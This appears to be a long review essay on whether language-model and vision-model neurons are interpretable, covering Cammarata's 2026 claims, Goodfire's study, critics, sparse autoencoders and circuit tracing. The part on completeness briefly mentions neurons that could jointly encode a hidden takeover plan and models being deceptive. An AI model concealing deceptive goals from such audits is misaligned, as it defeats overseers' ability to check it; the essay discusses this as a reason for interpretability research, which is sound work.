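His best-known example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors had ruled out a shared feature, because images optimized to excite the neuron showed whiskers and fur as well as car fronts. In 2026 he looked again at the same grid of images for a single shared feature and decided that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

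Several other inputs fit this reading. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron is also active for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The flames and pool tables are the most useful evidence, because the description "cats and cars" wouldn't lead us to expect either. The lack of response to the dobermann also helps, since a neuron for animal faces should respond to it.

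However, these examples don't show that the neuron detects only V shapes. If it did, we wouldn't expect an image optimized to excite it to contain whiskers or fur. The 2020 description also included cat legs, which aren't obviously V-shaped. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

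The revised claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't specify how much of the neuron's activation the shape explains. Suppose a plain V on a grey background raises the activation to 2, an ordinary cat's face to 10, and a cat's face altered to look round to 6. The neuron would respond more to the details of cats than to the shape. If the activations were instead 9, 10 and 1, "V-shape detector" would be a good description. A list of top images in which everything is pointed would fit either case.

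Under superposition, a network can put cats and cars on one neuron simply because they seldom appear together. In Cammarata's interpretation, the network groups them because they look alike in one respect. He says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred "pose neurons" that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. This could explain why the network passes information about cars to neurons that seem to be for dogs. A dog and a car facing the same way may have similar outlines, so a neuron that detects that outline would help the network recognize both. The network would still need other neurons to tell the dog from the car.

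Cammarata also offers a different explanation for why he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He blames faults in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made the result look worse. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has a better architecture but the same size and training data.

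If that figure is right, the total number of neurons can't have made the layer unreadable. But a layer that overflows seems to have too little room, and the superposition hypothesis predicts that things will share neurons when room is short. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the things that shared a neuron were unrelated than about whether they had to share.

### How a neuron might grow several meanings

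Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and adds related ones, each of which can lead to others. His example is a language model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Suppose that the neuron's top examples included the word "Riyadh" and an article about putting up shelves. Someone who saw only these two examples would probably call the neuron polysemantic, because they have nothing obvious in common. They are connected through "diy", which shares the letters "iy" with "Riyadh" and means "do it yourself".

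Recursive generalization and superposition both produce neurons that respond to several things. With superposition, many other groupings might have worked almost as well, so a researcher who knows that a neuron responds to citations can infer little about what else activates it. If neurons instead grow by adding related functions, as in recursive generalization, knowing one meaning helps the researcher find the others. Cammarata concludes that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate their meanings.

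He had a chance to use such a clue with a neuron in what he describes as a frontier language model. The neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a code that rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. At first he thought the mixture was arbitrary. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also turned out to involve "pr", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in a review of the essay on his blog, thezvi. In Base64, "pro" can appear as "cHJv", so the connection is hard to see in the encoded text.

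This is more convincing than the V shape because decoding leaves little room for interpretation. It still needs a control, since "pr" is common in English and a long web address may well contain "product" or "profile" by chance. A researcher should decode similar addresses that didn't activate the neuron and check that "pr" is much rarer in them.

Chains of related meanings need controls even more, because it is easy to build one between almost any two things. Suppose there are 10,000 concepts and each is plausibly related to 100 others at random. Two given concepts have a 1% chance of being directly related. If we allow one concept in between, the chance of a connection rises to about 63%, because each of the first concept's 100 related concepts has a 1% chance of being related to the second. After-the-fact explanations with two or three steps are therefore weak evidence unless they predict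 something new.

The "iy" neuron's history during training could provide such a prediction. If it grew in the way Cammarata describes, copies of the model saved at different stages should show it responding first to "iy", then to "diy", and only later to the full phrase. The superposition hypothesis gives no particular reason to expect that order, or any response to "diy" at all. Researchers could also hide the middle of a chain, ask someone to guess it from the two ends, and test the guess on the neuron.

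Even a well-supported chain wouldn't show whether the neuron has one meaning. Cammarata, quoted by Mowshowitz, recommends treating the two or three meanings of such a neuron as one group, since the network presumably treats them as similar. By the ICML paper's standard, we would also have to check how the rest of the model uses the neuron's output. If later layers use it in the same way after "iy" and after "do it yourself", the neuron could be a single variable. If they combine it with other neurons to separate the spelling from the hobby, the neuron would have two meanings, although its history would explain why they ended up together.

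Cammarata accepts that a neuron can be hard to explain because the tools are poor, the explanations drawn from them are poor, or the network learned badly because of its architecture or data. The neuron may also have grown offshoots or hold unrelated things in superposition. He thinks superposition is rare enough to ignore in practice. That claim is much stronger than saying researchers misread one neuron, and the toy networks described earlier show that training can produce superposition at least under some conditions.

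### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay drew attention mainly for its estimates of how many neurons are readable. The 2023 and 2026 figures differ enormously, but so do the methods used to produce them.

| Model | What researchers examined | Result | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 MLP neurons | 1.7% interpretable | A description by GPT-4 predicts activations well enough |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 neurons chosen at random | About 70% | The neuron has one main meaning, in Cammarata's estimate |
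| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles of neurons | About 90%; another 7%; 2–4% | One main job, often with small related offshoots; two related jobs; not yet understood |

Hindustan Times gives both figures for GPT-2 XL, and Mowshowitz quotes the figures for Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary. He also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

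The 2023 share of 1.7%, about 5,200 neurons, is based on OpenAI's scores for how well each description predicted a neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues counted only about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, so the 2023 share must be based on a somewhat lower cut-off.

A neuron with a single meaning could still miss that cut-off. GPT-4 might have written a bad description of it, as it often did for simple neurons, or the simulator might have misapplied a good one. The neuron's activation could also vary in strength in a way that no short description predicts. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that one automatic method could explain in 2023, and it isn't a good estimate of how many have a single meaning.

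The 70% comes from a different test. Cammarata used modern AI tools to study 500 neurons and counted about 350 that had one main meaning. A neuron can pass this test even if its description predicts its activations badly. At a rate of 1.7%, only eight or nine of the 500 would have passed. Some of the difference must come from better tools and more careful study, and some from an easier standard, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much comes from each. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is valuable, also warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% is not an "apples-to-apples jump".

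Scoring the new descriptions of the same 500 neurons with the 2023 method would make the comparison fairer. If the share above the old cut-off rose to 50%, better descriptions would explain most of the change, but if it rose only to 5%, most of the change would come from the change in standard. A sample of 500 is large enough, because if researchers judged 70% of it to have one main meaning, the margin of error from sampling would be about four percentage points either way.

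Errors of judgement could be much larger than that. Suppose an audit always recognizes a unit with one job but also finds "one job" in a share f of the units that really have several. If t is the true share with one job, the audit reports

t + (1 − t) × f

Suppose an audit reports that 90% of neurons have one meaning, and let f be the fraction of neurons with several meanings that it wrongly counts as having one. If f is 0.5, the true share of neurons with one meaning is 80%. If f is 0.8, the true share is only 50%. Researchers could measure f by mixing the top examples of two unrelated neurons, asking the same person or model what this artificial neuron responds to, and counting how often the answer is a single meaning.

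The value of f may be high when a capable language model writes the explanations. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators sometimes found shared properties even in random sentences, and language models can now propose far more elaborate connections than those annotators probably looked for. Cammarata says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common, and mentions one that tracks "a sense of righteousness" when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That description is narrow enough to test, because texts about disappointing bargains shouldn't activate the neuron. But if a researcher stretched it to cover every text on the list, the neuron could appear to have one meaning when it has three.

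The result of the Qwen audit also depends on its categories, which are one main job, two related jobs, and no explanation yet. No category covers a pole with two unrelated jobs, so any such poles would presumably be among the 2% to 4% that nobody understands. The 90% also includes poles with small offshoots. In a stricter audit, some of these would count as having two or three meanings, depending on how small and how closely related the offshoots were.

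Finally, the 90% figure counts poles, not neurons. Every neuron in a gated model such as Qwen3-32B has a positive and a negative pole. If 10% of the poles lack a single main job, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron lack one. The remaining 80% to 90% of neurons can still have two jobs each, one per pole. Counting poles separately is reasonable because later layers can distinguish them by the sign of the activation, but "most neurons have one meaning" would be a poor summary of the result. GPT-2 XL has no gates, and its neurons have in effect only a positive pole, so its 70% is closer in kind to Qwen's 90% than to its own 1.7%.

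### Does a description predict when a neuron fires?

Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can cover them, and that their activity is predictable. All five authors, including Cammarata, work for Goodfire, so the company is reporting its own results in both publications.

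The study first looks for the activations that matter to the model, then examines each neuron's subcircuits, the small circuits it takes part in, rather than only comparing the neuron's top examples. It groups similar subcircuits into "modes". Some neurons have one mode, some mostly have one, and others have several. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method is closer to the ICML paper's idea of a single causal role than Cammarata's test was, because two inputs belong to the same mode only if the model handles them similarly.

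The result depends partly on which activations the researchers count. Tigges and colleagues remove weaker activations and describe neurons within an "effective range". This is a fair way to define a neuron's function if the model works equally well without the weaker activations, but it would be misleading if they together carried information that the model needs.

Some activations outside that range appear to matter. Bringing back what the study calls double-negative activations, presumably those where the gate sum and the up sum are both negative, restores the model's reasoning. The Swish function turns a gate sum of −1.3 into about −0.28. If the up sum is −10, the activation is 2.8, which isn't small. A researcher who treated a neuron as inactive whenever its gate sum was negative would miss such cases.

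The study also compares neurons with random directions in the same space, which is necessary because random directions in BERT looked about as meaningful as its neurons. If a random direction also had one main mode and a short description, the method would be finding patterns that have nothing to do with neurons. But this is not a very hard test to pass. A random direction mixes all the neurons in a layer, so we would expect it to be harder to describe than a neuron even if most neurons had three or four meanings.

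According to summaries of the study, its descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron is active. The summaries don't include how often the neurons were active in the test, and without that the figure means very little. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. Always predicting that it is inactive would be 99.9% accurate. If a description led to correct predictions on all 10 of those tokens but false predictions of activity on 500 others, accuracy would still be 95%, although 98% of the positive predictions would be false.

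Most of these neurons probably fire rarely. One of the study's example descriptions is of a neuron that fires on the percent sign after "1" in arguments about the wealth of "the 1%", as in the Occupy protests. Such a neuron would be inactive on nearly every token in ordinary text, so predicting that it never fires would almost always be correct.

An accuracy of 95% would be much better evidence if the neuron were active on half the test examples, because always predicting "inactive" would then be right only 50% of the time. But a balanced test can still make a description look more precise than it would be on ordinary text. If the description wrongly predicts activity on 5% of inactive tokens, it would produce about 500 false alarms in ordinary text for every ten real activations.

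The choice of inactive examples matters just as much. A phrase such as "1% milk", or an article about a 1% rise in wages, is a better test of the scope of the description for "the 1%" neuron than an obviously unrelated text such as a soup recipe. Researchers should therefore report precision and recall separately, as Huang and colleagues did for the 2023 descriptions.

Tigges and colleagues use four kinds of test: detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis. In a detection test, a judge usually reads the description and decides whether the neuron is active on a given text. The 95% accuracy presumably comes from detection, since accuracy is a measure for yes-or-no answers like these. Simulation is harder because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates. Input synthesis usually means writing new texts from the description and checking whether they activate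 the neuron, which can reveal that a description fits only the examples it came from.

Unlike OpenAI's 2023 descriptions, Goodfire's also cover what a neuron does after it fires. According to the description of the neuron for "the 1%", its output goes to later neurons related to social class and shares of wealth. However, 95% accuracy in predicting when a neuron fires isn't evidence that the description of its effects is correct. Researchers would have to test that separately, for example by removing the neuron's output and checking whether those later neurons respond less to the relevant text.

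### What the critics dispute

Many of the most enthusiastic responses came from people at OpenAI. An employee who posts under the name Roon said that the essay might go down as a major moment in the history of science. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, thought the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in his longer response, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he warned that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows.

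OpenAI also had a possible commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, benefits if people believe networks are readable. These interests are a good reason for researchers without a stake in the company to repeat the audits, but they don't make the figures wrong.

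Interpretability researchers were generally less impressed. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Mowshowitz quotes a post by Evžen Wybitul that lists Leo Gao among the interpretability researchers who considered the essay merely "fine".

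Nanda's complaint about the definition is hard to dismiss. "One main job, often with small related offshoots" allows a neuron to respond to several things, and whether two things are related is a judgement. Cammarata replies that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation for it yet. He is right that some neurons seemed incoherent until someone looked more carefully. But if failing to find one meaning always shows that the observer should keep looking, no neuron could count as evidence against the theory. Counting modes is a better reply, since a neuron can turn out to have several.

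Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a research programme at Anthropic, provide evidence from outside Goodfire by studying what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron adds the same vector on every input, apart from its size and sign, so a neuron with two unrelated functions might add both concepts whenever it was active, even when only one was relevant. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

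This supports the idea that neurons' outputs are usually simple, but it isn't a third estimate of how many neurons have one meaning. The John neuron adds only one thing in both of its facts, even though the facts are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap counted cases in which two concepts appeared together, while Cammarata counted poles according to everything that activates them, so a network could do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

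The objection about completeness applies even if Cammarata's percentages are correct. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. The newspaper illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world, which accurate descriptions of both neurons would not reveal.

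A small share of unexplained neurons also becomes a larger problem when many neurons work together. Suppose that 3% of poles are unexplained and that a behaviour depends on 200 poles, about the number of neurons in some circuits researchers study. If the unexplained poles are spread at random, the circuit will contain six on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Some of those six may hardly matter, but a researcher who wants to show that the model isn't being deceptive can't assume they don't.

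Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's argument that a network gets easier to explain as researchers map more of it, because each neuron's description limits what its neighbours could plausibly be doing. Cammarata therefore thinks that explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that seem important. He considers "deception" a useful starting point, but expects deceptive behaviour to depend on smaller parts that researchers will miss unless they look at the details. He also raises the idea that understanding neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, which he labels highly speculative.

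The comparison with a jigsaw works only if the existing descriptions of neurons are right. If 10% are wrong, researchers relying on them could misread the surrounding neurons, and the mistaken descriptions would then seem to confirm one another. To check for this, researchers could use a partial map to predict what an unexamined neuron does, then test the prediction on text not used to build the map.

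Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, was not persuaded either. According to IBTimes UK, he answered the essay with a parable. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky slightly lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Mowshowitz expects the work to make some useful tasks easier, but sees no sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability, or that solving it would show them how to make an AI system's goals safe.

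## Is there a better unit than the neuron?

Even if most neurons have one main meaning, another unit might explain a network better. The main alternative is the feature learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder's encoder turns a layer's activations into a list of feature activations, most of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

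fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of neuron activations, x′ is the reconstruction and fᵢ is the activation of feature i. The encoder weights eᵢ and the bias cᵢ determine when the feature is active. The direction dᵢ has one number per neuron and a length of 1, and b is a bias that the encoder and decoder share. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

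The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and that Korean text activates them in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and citations in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). At a strength of 5, Korean gives (3, 4, 0) and a citation gives (3, 0, 4). The first neuron is at 3 in both cases, so its activation doesn't distinguish them. An encoder can give that neuron zero weight and use the weights (0, 1.25, 0) for the Korean feature. Leaving out the biases and the penalty, the feature's activation is then 5 on Korean and 0 on citations, and the decoder rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). The feature is a pattern over two neurons, one of which it shares with citations.

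Real autoencoders usually have more features than the layer has neurons. Many combinations of features could then produce the same activations, and the penalty favors those with few active features. There are more powerful algorithms for this problem, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover features the model can't access. An autoencoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

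In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer. The largest had 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096, or eight per neuron, in detail. One of the researchers rated the interpretability of 162 features and neurons, using examples from across each one's activation range. The features were much more interpretable, according to Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. Sampling the whole range is a better test than looking only at top examples, but ratings by one member of the team that built the autoencoder aren't strong evidence about features in general. The team also looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an autoencoder had worked, but found nothing satisfactory.

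### Do people find learned features easier to recognize?

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine that activated it weakly, and two new images. The participant then chose the new image that shared a pattern with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Each participant saw either neurons or learned directions, but not both.

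The directions came from non-negative matrix factorization rather than an SAE. Both methods approximate activations as sums of learned directions, but the factorization allows no negative numbers. The team began with 80 neurons in each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

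| Experiment | Neurons, correct | Learned directions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer correctly without seeing the pattern. If the strongly activating images all showed fish and the weakly activating ones showed dogs, they could choose the fish. For the other two experiments, the team picked weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones or from related categories, and in ResNet50 the advantage of learned directions grew. The team acknowledged that this only partly removed the problem.

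If participants either recognized the pattern or guessed, the second row of the table implies that they recognized it for about 70% of learned directions and 52% of neurons. This is a real advantage for learned directions, though many neurons were readable too. Participants also did better with learned directions from deeper layers, but depth made no clear difference for neurons. The directions were no less important than the neurons to the networks' decisions, so the team hadn't gained readability just by choosing less relevant units.

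ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 when the units were learned directions, but there was no significant difference when the units were neurons. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, which they take as a sign of more superposition. This evidence is indirect, because directions can also lie between the neuron axes without superposition.

The experiments tested one direction per neuron, chosen because it was prominent in that neuron's top images, so we can't conclude that a typical direction from a dictionary for the whole layer would do as well. They also didn't test what the directions respond to at moderate activations.

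### Do learned features separate concepts better?

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, which the conference EACL published in 2026, compared language models with their autoencoders on labelled text, such as news articles in four categories. They reasoned that a unit can be active for two concepts and still tell them apart if its activations for one are consistently higher. For each unit, they therefore compared the whole distribution of activations across k concepts:

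D = √((H(M) − average H(Pᵢ)) / log₂ k)

where Pᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of these distributions and H is entropy. D is 0 if the unit's activations look the same for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all.

In Gemma-2-2B, the average score on the news articles was 0.37 for the model's own units, 0.65 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The autoencoders also scored higher on the other four datasets. But the researchers set D to 1 whenever a unit's activations all come from one concept, so a feature active on only one word in the whole dataset would get a perfect score. Wider autoencoders tend to have more such rare features, which may explain part of their advantage.

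The team also tried to remove one concept from the model while keeping the others. Their method weakens an activation according to how likely it is to have come from the unwanted concept. If an activation of 4 is three times as common in sports articles as in the other three categories combined, there is a 75% chance that it came from sport, so the method reduces it by 75%, to 1. The team counted a removal as successful if accuracy or confidence fell more for the unwanted concept than for the others. Changing autoencoder features worked better than changing the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the team instead set the relevant features or units to zero, the features did better in only 19 of 40, so their advantage depends on how the activations are changed.

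None of this is much evidence against MLP neurons, because the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, like the units in the BERT study. An autoencoder that separates concepts better than these arbitrary coordinates might not separate them better than MLP neurons, which each have their own nonlinearity.

### Features of a random network

A good description of a feature doesn't establish that the network learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with randomized weights. They took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. In a separate prompt, they gave a model the description and a text with certain tokens marked, and asked whether the marks were in the right places.

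In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell a trained one-block transformer from a random one. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

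A possible explanation is that a random transformer, though it can't predict text, still gives the word "dog" a similar vector each time. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that vector, and "the word dog" describes that feature very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

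Autoencoders may still find something in trained models, but a high average score isn't enough to show that they do. The same problem affects descriptions of neurons, since a detector for a single word is easy to describe whether or not the network uses it. Goodfire's comparison of neurons with random directions doesn't address this, because those directions were in a trained model.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether autoencoder features distinguish the senses of words with several meanings. They found that autoencoders that did better on their training objective, a trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, did not necessarily have more monosemantic features.

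### Reconstruction error, splitting and absorption

A list of neuron activations is exact, but an autoencoder leaves part of them unexplained. The penalty guarantees some error. If a feature should have an activation of 5, training minimizes (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, f is 4.8, so the reconstruction is 4% too small. Many newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 32 in Heap and colleagues' experiments. They still leave some error, because 32 features are rarely enough to reconstruct the activations exactly.

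Small errors in reconstructing a model's activations can make its predictions much worse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as it would have with 10% of its training compute. The features therefore miss some of what the model uses to predict text, and an explanation in terms of those features misses it too.

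In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A feature for legal text might become separate features for contracts, statutes and court rulings. These may be real distinctions, and someone studying contracts might prefer the narrower features. But the number of features depends on the autoencoder size the researcher chose. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have a feature for every example in its training data and explain nothing.

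In feature absorption, a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some of the inputs where the broader one should be active. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "snake" in perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 when the word is "snake". Using two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can instead learn a "snake" feature that points halfway between the two directions. That feature reconstructs the same activations by itself with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The "begins with S" feature is then active on "sand" and "silver" but not on "snake". Its top examples would all begin with S, so a researcher who used it to detect such words would not notice that it misses "snake".

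### Tracing a behaviour through neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption make learned features polysemantic, and doubt that autoencoders were needed to find small circuits. They tested this with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The score, m, is the correct verb's logit minus the wrong verb's logit. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by their influence on the score, kept the top k as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

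To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and measured its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

where "none" means that every unit is at its average. They then did the reverse, replacing only the units in the circuit, and measured completeness:

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

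Suppose the whole model's score is 5 and falls to 1 when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone scores 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the rest of the model without it scores 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Both measures are necessary because networks have backups. Even if a circuit can produce the right verb by itself, other neurons could also produce it without the circuit, and only the completeness score would reveal them.

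Using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs shrank neuron circuits a hundredfold, but they were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The remaining gap came from integrated gradients, the method used to rank units. It averages slopes over several steps, much like the attribution score for knowledge neurons, and it is slow and gives noisy estimates in deep networks.

The RelP method uses a single slope from a simplified copy of the model. On each input, the copy treats the attention patterns and normalization divisors as constants and replaces the Swish function with multiplication by a constant. For a gate sum of 2, Swish gives 1.76, so the copy multiplies by 0.88. Each unit's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by the slope of m in the copy.

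Gated neurons need one more rule because their activation is a product of two parts. If the gate contributes 3 and the up sum is 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each part by its slope credits the gate with 3 × 2 = 6 and the up sum with 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the activation. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to choose units and tested the circuits on the real model.

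With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did about as well as autoencoder features. Neurons also did well when the team ranked units using single sentences instead of matched pairs. The comparison even gave the autoencoders an advantage, because the team could include an autoencoder's error, which contains everything the features missed, as a single node.

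However, the autoencoders decomposed attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder decomposed MLP activations. A dictionary trained on the same activations as the neurons might need fewer units than either the neurons or these autoencoders. The neuron circuits also cover only part of the computation. Two hundred neurons are enough only because the attention heads, which aren't nodes in the circuits, keep running and pass information about the subject to the verb's position.

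### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to trace how another model answers such a question. A transcoder is like an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the outputs of later MLP layers.

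For the Dallas question, RelP identified 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The team used Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions to select 23 of them and sort these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

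Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. Its negative pole responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The team multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals, and in a majority of them they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is stronger evidence than most tests of knowledge neurons produced, since Niu and colleagues had found that changing those neurons seldom changed the top word. The result is also consistent with the neuron helping the model get from a state to its capital, because the model still seems to know which state is involved but no longer names the capital.

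### Is a sparse circuit an understood one?

A circuit with few nodes isn't necessarily easy to understand. If a whole MLP layer counted as one node, many circuits would have only a few nodes, but we wouldn't understand them any better. Faithfulness and completeness have the same limitation, because they measure whether a circuit produces the behaviour, not whether anyone can explain how it does.

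In the Texas circuit, for example, the team picked 23 of the 257 neurons (9%) because their descriptions seemed meaningful. They also looked for groups that Lindsey and colleagues had already described, so the match between the two models is less surprising than if they had sorted all the neurons without knowing about those groups. Some labels are approximate. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un".

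Connections are a bigger obstacle. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used RelP to rank the connections between the top 1,000 neurons. The best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Nobody can read that many, even with a perfect description of every neuron. The researchers agree that their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

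Their results remove one major argument for autoencoders, that neurons can't give small circuits, but they don't show which unit is easier to understand. Finding that out would require people or models to explain circuits of both kinds and use the explanations to predict the effects of new changes.

### Using pieces of the weights as units

Neurons and autoencoder features both divide up activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. Researchers at Apollo Research introduced it in 2025, and several of them have continued the work at Goodfire. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the original method split all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original, with only a few in use on each example. It was too expensive for anything but very small networks and sensitive to its settings. To make the approach more practical, Bushnaq,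 Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used smaller pieces. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. If v is (3, 0) and u is (1, 2), the input (2, 5) gives a dot product of 6 and an output of (6, 12). A neuron's input weights form such a piece, where v holds the weights and u is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. The method could therefore find neurons as its units, but it can also find pieces that involve many neurons.

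A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is on each token, from 0 to 1. Training favors estimates that count as few pieces as possible as necessary. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is partly or completely removed. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. This test counts both as necessary, because removing only one changes the score by 3. A simpler test might call both unnecessary, because removing them together changes nothing.

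There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the 2025 method tried random ones. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 pieces in use. On average, 205 of them were necessary on any one token.

The requirement also discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one useful piece with ten narrow copies and marked only one as necessary on each token, some of the other nine would often be switched on during training too, making the output much too large. The researchers trained four decompositions with different limits on the number of pieces, the largest limit being eight times the smallest. All four used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, whereas transcoders used more features when given room for more.

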